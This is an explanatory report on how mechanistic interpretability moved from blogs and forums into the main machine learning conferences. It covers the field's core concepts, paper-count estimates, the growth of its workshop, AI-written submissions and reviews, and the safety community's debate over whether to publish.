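# How mechanistic interpretability won recognition at mainstream machine learning conferences

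## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what counts as recognition?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers design the training process but do not choose the weights, and they can rarely say how the finished network gets from a question to an answer. Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

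Until about mid-2023, researchers who called their work mechanistic interpretability published mostly on company blogs and internet forums. By 2025 they had papers in the proceedings of the largest machine learning conferences and their own workshops alongside them. Researchers use the name in at least four ways, and a conference prize and a popular download are evidence of different kinds of recognition. Judging whether the work earned its standing therefore requires some care with both terms.

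### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers describe activations geometrically. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", that the network represents internally. The network often represents a feature as a direction in this space, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

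Some neurons (a neuron is one number in the list) respond to a single feature, but most neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible reason, which they call superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three features, A, B and C, that share a layer with only two dimensions. Their directions are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. A points to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). The activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adds the results, and replaces any negative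 total with zero (an operation called ReLU).

| Features present | Activations | Totals for A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network reads it perfectly. When two are present, it picks out the right features but at half their strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading could distinguish this input from an empty one. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each feature independently occurs in one input out of 100, about three inputs in 100 contain any feature, and 99% of those contain exactly one.

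Elhage and colleagues found that small networks arrive at such arrangements through training alone. They gave a two-dimensional layer five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

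If the hypothesis is right, inspecting neurons one by one will not work, and researchers need a way to find the directions. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### Circuits, and how strong a claim can be

A list of features doesn't show how the network uses them. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. In a standard example, a language model continues the repeating sequence ABABA with B. Attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, are part of the explanation. Some heads search for an earlier A, and others work with them to attend to whatever came after it. Researchers judge a proposed circuit partly by its faithfulness, meaning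 how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues sort claims of this kind into six levels of strength. For a supposed feature for French text, the weakest claim is that the activations help someone guess whether a text is French. The second is that a stated type of decoder can read this property off accurately. Evidence for both usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. The third claim is that researchers have recovered the direction itself. The fourth is that the model behaves as before when researchers replace the activations with a reconstruction. The fifth is causal and requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers alter the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The strongest claim is that the explanation correctly predicts what the model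 will do under changes that nobody used in building the explanation.

Success at one level does not necessarily imply success at the levels below it. The levels are useful mainly because readers can mistake a sound result at one level for a result at a higher one. For example, a probe can detect French in a model's activations without showing whether the model uses that information.

### One name, four meanings

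The most common definition compares the work to reverse engineering. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2021 as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a test fails, the researcher revises either the hypotheses or the choice of parts. Other approaches study a network without describing its computation. Behavioural evaluation compares inputs with outputs, and input attribution estimates which words or pixels influenced a decision.

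In practice the label covers both more and less than the definition suggests. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, at the level of its intermediate representations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, which formed largely around concern about AI safety.
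- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

A linguist might train a probe for grammatical number and publish the result at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the centre of the older NLP interpretability community. The paper would be mechanistic in both the broad technical and broad cultural senses. It would not meet the narrow technical definition, because a probe alone doesn't establish causation, or the narrow cultural one, because its author doesn't belong to the right community. A safety researcher's forum post that examines only a model's answers could meet both cultural definitions without meeting either technical one.

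Specialists also draw the boundary inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a 2022 guide in which Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the paper Nanda credited with the technique. Activation patching transplants activations from one run of a model into another. Barez and colleagues first require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims that rest on interventions. Under their formal definition a few pages later, the work need only examine internal computations in relation to behaviour.

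This matters for measuring the subfield's growth. A search for "mechanistic" in titles and abstracts misses researchers who do the same work under another name, and it registers growth when they adopt the word. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP interpretability researchers did adopt it, to signal that they were taking part in the newer community's conversation, so some of the rise in a keyword count may be relabelling. From here on, mechanistic interpretability means research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations (its weights and activations), whoever carries it out. This is close to the broad technical sense, but it also requires that the work explain something. Counts of a keyword, or of one community's papers, only approximate the amount of such research.

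### How the conferences work

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences more than in journals. The three leading general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), usually held in December; ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), held in July; and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), held in spring. Authors submit complete papers months ahead. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a submission deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September. Papers that pass review appear in the conference's proceedings and make up its main track.

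Review is double-blind, meaning that authors remove their names from the submission and reviewers stay anonymous. But authors may post the same paper online under their own names, so their anonymity is incomplete. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 handbook not to look for such copies, but does not treat finding one by accident as a conflict of interest. A reviewer may well recognise a widely discussed paper from a famous laboratory.

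Reviewers at NeurIPS grade each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and add an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs the reviews and the authors' reply and proposes a decision, which senior area chairs and program chairs then settle. Significance depends partly on whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them, so reviewers are partly predicting a paper's popularity, which gives an advantage to subjects with an eager following. In their handbook, the organisers warn area chairs that unfashionable subjects are often treated unfairly, to the benefit of more mainstream approaches.

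About a quarter of submissions are accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, a smaller group are named spotlights, and very few are given as talks, known as orals. NeurIPS had 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals that year, according to root (2025), a forum user who reposted the official announcement. For ICML 2025, Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* list 3,260 acceptances from 12,107 submissions, with 313 spotlights and 108 orals. Roughly one accepted paper in 69 was an oral at NeurIPS, compared with one in 30 at ICML, so it is risky to add up orals across conferences as if they were equal. Committees also award prizes to a few papers each year.

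Workshops are specialist meetings, typically a day long, held in the days after the main sessions. Groups of organisers first compete to run them. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid workshop proposals for this year's meeting and accepted 102, about 22%. Authors then compete to have papers accepted by those workshops, where review is lighter than in the main track and papers are often only a few pages long. Researchers use workshops to try out unfinished work. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning they publish no formal proceedings, and both NeurIPS and ICML allow papers from these workshops to be submitted to the main track later as new work. Adding workshop papers to main-track papers therefore risks counting the same result twice.

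### Six kinds of recognition

Acceptance to a main track shows that a few reviewers and an area chair found a paper sound and interesting, but its results may still be wrong. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors may put their code and data. Peer review is also under strain. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown exponentially, much faster than the supply of good reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe concern in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* about a large volume of papers that do not necessarily advance the field.

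A conference distinction, such as a spotlight, an oral presentation or a prize, is evidence that informed people ranked a paper above hundreds or thousands of other accepted ones. They usually judge it within months of its completion, before other groups have had much time to repeat the experiments.

A dedicated workshop shows that a subject has capable organisers and enough interest to win one of a conference's limited workshop slots. It is weak evidence of the quality of any single paper presented there.

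Citations measure how much other authors felt they had to take a work into account. A citation that refutes a paper counts as much as one that endorses it, and papers in a large subfield collect more citations than equally good papers in a small one.

Other researchers may reuse a paper's code, trained SAEs or benchmark. This kind of recognition is harder to win by reputation alone, because people who adopt a tool put their own time into it and notice when it breaks. But they may choose it because it is free and convenient, and a tool that runs smoothly can still give misleading explanations.

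Use in industry can show that a method helps with a practical task if the company has compared it with a simpler baseline. Without that comparison, adoption may reflect little more than an in-house team's enthusiasm, especially if the company also invented the method.

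## How large is its share of the main conferences and workshops?

In 2025, about one in 200 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences dealt with mechanistic interpretability, up from about one in 930 two years earlier. These figures are based on counts in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) and are probably too low, because they depend on authors using the subfield's name. Mechanistic interpretability makes up a much larger share of papers on explainability, the wider effort to help people understand why models produce their outputs. That share reached 30% at one recent conference. Submissions to the subfield's own workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, but AI-written papers account for some of that growth.

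### A keyword count of 80,814 papers

Khanbayov and Kurban collected the accepted main-track papers of ACL, CVPR (a leading computer vision conference), ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2017 to 2025. To find each paper's topics, they ran a program called KeyBERT on its title and any author-supplied keywords. KeyBERT represents the meaning of this text and of each candidate phrase as lists of numbers, then favors the phrases closest in meaning to the text while avoiding near-synonyms. The researchers matched the chosen phrases to a fixed vocabulary so that "LLM" and "large language model" could count as one topic.

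| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All main-track papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The conferences accepted 63% more papers in 2025 than in 2023. The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 7.7-fold over the same period, so the subfield's share rose nearly fivefold, mostly in the final year.

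Mechanistic interpretability remains a small subject. In 2025 the label "large language models" covered about 1,296 papers, "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward) about 595, and "reasoning" 216. Mechanistic interpretability had roughly as many papers as retrieval-augmented generation (letting a chatbot look up documents before it answers), which had 97. It grew 3.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, which ranks ninth among the ten especially fast-growing topics that Khanbayov and Kurban list.

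This keyword count misses papers that do the same work under another name. Variants of the same keyword were also not all merged, since "large language model" and "large language models" still appear as separate topics in the final popularity ranking. Both problems lower the count in any given year. But the growth rate may be inflated if researchers have adopted the term for work they previously called something else. Barez and colleagues describe once-separate communities in language and vision converging under the term.

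Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the subfield could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but their own test of this kind of forecast gives some reason for caution. Their rule for identifying topics about to surge required a topic to be recent, accelerating, present at three or more of the five conferences, and not yet large. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied the rule to 223 topics as they stood in 2022. Only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged (27%) at least tripled their annual paper count by 2025, though that was twice the rate among all 223. To reach 300 papers, mechanistic interpretability would also have to triple, and in two years instead of three.

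### Its share of explainability research

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) started from explainability papers rather than all of machine learning. They argue that explainability researchers have produced too many methods before agreeing on what an explanation is for, and they audited the recent literature to support this. ICML accepted the paper for its 2026 proceedings.

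The audit began with a search of abstracts from NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, for the words "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each remaining paper by whether it mainly claimed to study the explainability of machine learning models, which left 617 papers. The same model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether the paper claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability. The questions cover what authors claim about their work, not whether the work is sound.

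Moshkovitz and colleagues report their results as percentages. The paper counts in the table below are the whole numbers that give those percentages, and the last column divides each count by Khanbayov and Kurban's total for that conference.

| Conference | Explainability papers | Of which mechanistic | Share of explainability papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 3 | 7.9% | 0.2% |
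| ICML 2024 | 81 | 14 | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 113 | 20 | 17.7% | 0.6% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 124 | 29 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 18 | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 49 | 30.1% | 1.3% |

The mechanistic share rose at all three conferences. A few papers can change the figure for a single conference considerably. Two more mechanistic papers at ICML 2023, for example, would have raised the share there from 7.9% to 13%. The combined share for the three conferences is less sensitive to such small changes, and it rose from 17% in the earlier year to 25% in the later one.

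The accuracy of the answers is harder to judge. Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question, answered them by hand, and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The pairs were also spread over 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned mechanistic interpretability, too few to give a reliable estimate of the error rate on that question.

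The audit produced much higher counts than the keyword method. For 2024 it implies 61 mechanistic papers at three conferences, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 at five. The most likely reason is that the two methods used different tests for inclusion. Khanbayov and Kurban might not count a paper entitled "Sparse autoencoders find features for grammar" if its keyword was "sparse autoencoders", while a language model that read the paper would probably identify it as mechanistic. A language model may also count too many papers, particularly if it classifies any study of a network's internals as mechanistic. Neither method is clearly right, but together they suggest that the subfield made up between 0.2% and 0.7% of papers in 2024.

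The much larger percentages in the audit, such as 30.1% at ICLR 2025, are shares of explainability research rather than of the whole conference. Mechanistic interpretability has become a large part of that research, which makes up only about 2% to 4% of these conferences.

Even the audit may understate how prominent mechanistic interpretability is within explainability. Averaged across the conferences, the most common topic was concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs, at 31% of papers. Mechanistic interpretability came second at 19%, just ahead of methods that estimate which parts of an input influenced the output, at 18%. A paper could belong to more than one category, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many SAE papers are presented as mechanistic interpretability. The 19% would still exclude any SAE paper that Gemini did not also class as mechanistic, although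 many such papers would meet this report's definition.

The subfield's presence also varies between research communities. When the researchers repeated the exercise on related papers from 2025, they found that 26.8% of those at ACL were mechanistic, but only 7.7% of those at CVPR. This fits the subfield's concentration on language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues give 1,978 accepted papers for ACL 2025, while Khanbayov and Kurban list 4,547. If the smaller number is correct, and none of the 100 mechanistic papers were among the extra papers in the larger count, the subfield's overall share in 2025 would rise only slightly, from 0.51% to 0.58%.

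On average, 77% of the accepted papers in the audit proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations. Only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% reported a study with human users. These figures cover explainability papers in general, so they cannot show whether mechanistic papers were better or worse than the rest. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to someone, and largely exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. Although mechanistic interpretability was popular in the proceedings, only four of the 34 practitioners in their small survey had used it in the project they described.

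### Early figures for 2026

ICLR offers the best early evidence on main-track papers in 2026 because authors file each submission under a primary subject area. Across the 2025 and 2026 conferences, 355 accepted papers were filed under "interpretability and explainable AI", or 3.9% of the 9,061 total reported by ICLR (2026). Among those 355, "mechanistic interpretability" is the most common keyword after "interpretability". About 65 papers list it, which is 0.7% of all ICLR papers over the two years. The true share is probably higher, since authors could have filed other mechanistic papers under language models or safety.

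These figures combine two years, so they do not show whether the share rose in 2026. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers that year, 45% more than in 2025, even though its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. If the audit was right about 49 mechanistic interpretability papers at ICLR 2025, the 2026 conference would have had to accept about 71 for the share to stay the same.

ICML grew even faster. It received 23,918 submissions in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), nearly twice the 12,107 that Paper Copilot lists for 2025. The university was announcing that Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* had received a spotlight, which it says went to the top 2.2% of submissions, or about 530 papers. This shows that interpretability work could still stand out among far more submissions, but one spotlight is not evidence of the subfield's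 share. Because the conferences are growing, a record number of mechanistic papers in 2026 would not by itself be a sign of rising recognition.

### The workshop series

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML in July 2024. In an internet forum announcement, one of its founders called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field", meaning a sign that appears only after the change it reflects. The paper counts support this description. By Khanbayov and Kurban's strict count, 13 papers had already reached the main tracks in 2023, and the audit implies 23 at ICML and NeurIPS alone. But the number of main-track papers grew fastest after the workshop, so it may also have encouraged some of that growth.

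The workshop's founders called it the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. That description fits the name better than the research, because the NLP interpretability community already had a regular workshop, BlackboxNLP. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop to November 2018, more than five years before the mechanistic interpretability workshop. A conference in the ACL family introduced a track for interpretability and analysis in July 2020.

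The workshop's founders invited short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to eight. They welcomed software, datasets, negative results and position pieces, as well as research outside what they called "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. For the second edition, at NeurIPS 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) likewise invited any paper that advanced the use of a network's internal states to understand it. This breadth makes it easier for the workshop to attract submissions, and the totals therefore cover more than one style of research.

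| Edition | Submissions | Growth since previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | 2.2-fold |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | 2.5-fold |

The first increase took 17 months and the second only seven. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the NeurIPS edition. They were proposing a third workshop and so had reason to present the second as a success, but attendance is still useful evidence. Attendees gave up part of a day at a conference with many rival events, whereas authors can submit a workshop paper with little effort. ICML accepted the proposal as one of the 44 workshops it announced for July (ICML, 2026).

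Some of the 801 submissions may also appear in main-track counts for the same year. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for its third edition, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed unpublished work, papers already accepted to ICML's main conference, and papers under review at NeurIPS.

Interpretability workshops are not all part of one series. Researchers also held them at CVPR 2025 and ICML 2025, and the NeurIPS 2026 programme includes another. ICML's listing for its 2025 workshop includes a poster for MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, with 23 presenters.

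The workshop grew rapidly, and in 2026 ICML allocated it roughly 200 places for posters in the hall, enough for about a quarter of the submissions. The program chairs created a category of virtual posters so that they would not have to reject papers that met their standard just because the hall was full. The acceptance rate for 2026 therefore depends on whether it includes virtual posters. The 25% ceiling on in-person posters reflects the size of the venue, so it is not comparable with the main-track acceptance rate at NeurIPS, which is also roughly 25%.

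### AI-written submissions

The program chairs also noticed that abstracts had become harder to understand. Although they are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times and still did not understand its claims. Reviewers complained about spending time on low-effort papers that seemed machine-written. After the review process, the chairs measured the problem by running the submissions and reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

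Pangram divides a text into windows, typically of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated writing. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. The workshop chairs closely followed the procedure of NeurIPS (2026). Its chairs for position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting results, had used Pangram to enforce a rule that humans must substantially write these papers.

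Before relying on the AI-text detector Pangram, the NeurIPS chairs ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all older than ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%. They also had an AI model alter ten short passages by human authors. Pangram did not flag passages that the model had only proofread or lightly edited, or any in which the model had written 20% or less of the text. It did flag passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. Ten passages are a small sample, but together with the 2022 papers they suggest that Pangram rarely flags text that people wrote themselves.

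However, the scores are less precise than they look. A score of 100% means that every window contains enough AI-like writing to be flagged, not that AI wrote every word. The scores also depend heavily on the length of the windows. When the NeurIPS chairs shortened them to about 100 words, the proportion of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that fall may reflect fewer mistaken flags, but the detector also became less sensitive. Ten papers written by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven of them reached 90% with the shorter ones.

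Pangram measures style, so it cannot show whether an AI system also chose the question, ran the experiments or invented the results. A researcher who did careful work and then had a chatbot write it up in fluent English could get the same score as someone who gave an AI agent a single instruction and submitted the result. Pangram also gave the workshop chairs free use of its software, so the company had a stake in how useful the analysis looked.

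With those limits in mind, the chairs found that AI-generated writing had become more common with each edition. Authorship patterns, which do not depend on the detector, also changed. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24%, or roughly 200 papers, in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one paper in the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers scored higher than average for AI-generated text. This is what one would expect if AI tools let one person produce papers that used to need a team, or several papers in the time one used to take.

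Before review, the chairs used automatic checks to flag abstracts with high Pangram scores and bibliographies with references that do not exist. A chair then read each flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (7.4%) at this stage. There may have been more poor AI-written work than this, because a paper with a readable abstract and real references got through even if its experiments were poor. The chairs later asked for permission to publish high-scoring abstracts as examples, but nearly all the authors declined.

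More than 90% of the spotlight papers, the ones reviewers liked best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-like. AI-detection scores rose steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and rejected and desk-rejected papers contained the most AI-like writing. The pattern is partly circular for the desk rejections, because the chairs had used Pangram to find some of them, but this doesn't affect the result for the spotlights. The comparison doesn't show whether heavy users of AI do weaker research or reviewers mark down sound research because its prose irritates them.

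Reviewers have also started using AI. Almost every review in 2024 appeared to be human-written. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of the reviews, and flagged 17% of reviews in full. The chairs then compared AI-written and human-written reviews of heavily AI-written papers, leaving out papers and reviews that the detector could not classify with confidence.

| Reviews of heavily AI-written papers | Mean recommendation |
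|---|---|
| Human-written reviews | 3.08 |
| AI-generated reviews | 3.82 |

Such a gap could arise by chance if the AI-generated reviews happened to fall on better papers, so the chairs looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, the AI-generated reviews recommended scores 1.38 points higher on average and were more favourable on all four component ratings. This comparison controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers, and people who use a chatbot to write their reviews may be more lenient or less careful with any paper. Either way, an AI-written paper stood to gain from an AI-written review, which makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality.

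These problems also affect machine learning more broadly. In samples of 996 submissions to the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Single-author papers at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* increased 13-fold in one year. The journal has introduced annual quotas, under which someone who writes only alone may submit at most two papers a year unless they also review or edit for it. The workshop chairs instead favour publishing all authors' names after review, including those of rejected papers, as ICLR already does. They reason that people will take more care over work that anyone can look up.

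Submission counts have therefore become a poor, though not worthless, sign of the subfield's health. Single-author papers account for a little over a quarter of the workshop's growth between 2024 and 2026, but submissions with more than one author still rose from about 130 to about 600. After the desk rejections, 742 papers went to reviewers, more than twice the number submitted to the previous edition. Interest in the subject has almost certainly grown, but by less than the raw totals suggest. Nobody can say by how much, because these adjustments keep AI-written papers with several authors and exclude honest work by single authors.

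The deeper problem is that a submission usually represented weeks or months of work in 2024, but by 2026 it might represent an afternoon with an AI agent. The chairs note that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly the size of ICLR in 2022. If that happens, the count will reflect how easy it is to produce a paper more than the standing of mechanistic interpretability. Accepted main-track papers are a safer measure because they have had to pass review, provided that human reviewers have read them.

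## Why did the early work appear on blogs, and how did it reach conferences?

The founders of mechanistic interpretability published online because they wanted interactive figures and short, exploratory articles, which did not fit the conference paper format. Many of the people who joined them came from the AI safety community, where researchers usually shared their work in forum posts, and some of them thought reaching a wider audience would do harm. Researchers from this group began submitting to the main machine learning conferences in 2022. By then, researchers at the ACL conferences had spent years publishing similar work on language models, and several complained that the newcomers were repeating it.

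### From a journal to a company website

Distill was an online machine learning journal that published from 2016 to 2021. Its articles had interactive diagrams, which a PDF does not allow. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began the Circuits thread there, a series about InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons. Their opening essay, *Zoom In* (2020), argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Later articles covered much narrower subjects, such as the family of neurons that detect curves.

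A few neurons were an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper, so Distill gave the circuits thread its own rules. Authors wrote short pieces, the editors invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and anyone could join the discussion on an open Slack channel. Earlier contributors decided what else to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The circuits work therefore began under lighter scrutiny than a conference paper would face, and the journal told readers to treat it as early-stage research.

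Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to persuade sceptics to reconsider interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output, and that many researchers had come to distrust these maps. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague there had dismissed all interpretability research because of them.

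The journal Distill paused in July 2021. The editors of Distill (2021) explained that the volunteers who ran it were burnt out, partly because they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping the authors with diagrams and prose. They also wrote a fair number of the articles themselves, which some critics saw as a kind of corruption. They had lost faith in the journal's original purpose of winning academic credit for unconventional work. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by publication in a journal. They concluded that most authors would do better to publish on their own websites.

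Olah was one of four people who drafted that editorial, and several Circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* opened in December 2021 with a mathematical account of small transformers. The team said on the site that it would previously have submitted such articles to Distill. Alongside long reports, it posted material that conferences would mostly not have accepted, such as exercises, rough videos, software descriptions, informal notes and, by early 2024, monthly collections of small updates.

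The Distill editors acknowledged that authors who publish their own work give up the benefits of journal review, which can catch errors, give feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask, and push groups at different institutions to answer one another's criticism. They thought informal comments from colleagues were usually faster and more constructive, and the editors may well be right when it comes to finding mistakes. But authors choose which colleagues to ask, and people in the same circle are unlikely to notice that a different research community has already done the work.

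### Forums and private channels

Researchers outside Anthropic wrote mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. They also talked on Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops. Much was shared only by word of mouth, and people outside those conversations had to wait for summaries such as *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022). In that post, the AI safety company Conjecture summarised discussions among its own researchers, researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers.

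A forum post could still have a lasting influence. In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described the logit lens, a way of converting a language model's activations at each layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that mechanistic interpretability researchers use the method widely, although critics say it gives a very incomplete account of what causes the model's output.

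### The dispute over publishing

Some members of the safety community thought the research was already too public. They worried that companies might use a better understanding of neural networks to build more powerful AI before anyone had solved alignment, the problem of making such systems do what people intend. In early 2023 the worry centred on H3, a new design for language models. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, people on Twitter feared that H3 was an advance in AI capabilities that had come out of interpretability research, and their concern helped prompt a longer discussion of the problem.

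*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) described three ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. A finding might improve models directly or inspire somebody else's design, or interpretability tools might help engineers test their changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two recent capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's report on induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern such as ABABA, as a core motivation.

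They were not very reassured that this list was short. They expected tools good enough to help with alignment to help with capabilities too, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still weak. They also expected a small number of findings to account for most of the effect, good or bad. If so, a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

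In favor of academic publishing, Hobbhahn and Chan argued that alignment probably requires many people to build on one another's results, and that authors check their work more carefully when they know others will read it. Publishing also gives legitimacy to people who are not yet established. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability suited academic venues unusually well because it is less speculative than most AI safety research and overlaps with existing fields.

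They proposed matching the audience to the risk. Researchers could circulate a private document among people they trusted, post on a forum, upload a paper to arXiv (a website for sharing papers without peer review), or submit to a conference. A foundational insight should start as a private document, while another example of a circuit carried very little risk and could be published widely.

The people they consulted disagreed sharply. The safety researcher Nate Soares ideally wanted a large community that shared its findings freely among its members but withheld them from everyone else. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and feared that too much caution would paralyse it. Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* were split in the same way. One thought Anthropic's transformer circuits reports were great work but still expected that publishing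 them had been harmful, because improving a model seems to be easier than understanding one. An academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that colleagues and students would publish something anyway, and asked whether the safety community would prefer it to be capabilities research.

Another commenter argued that the harm secrecy does depends on how the field makes progress. A small group can keep one big insight quiet without losing much, but secrecy does a lot of harm when progress comes from software, because a tool improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it.

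There is some evidence for the original worry. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models. But much of that study was informal and guided by intuition, unlike the structured circuits work that Hobbhahn and Chan were discussing, so it is only weak evidence that keeping circuits research private would have slowed anyone down.

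Other critics of the forum culture thought the community was too isolated. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) described urging safety researchers outside universities to write for machine learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they lacked the time and skills to write academic papers. Krueger, an academic, thought they were overlooking people with valuable expertise whom they had never met, and concluded that funders should require grant recipients to produce work that outsiders could read. Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that staying out of academic venues shields researchers from more skilled and experienced competitors.

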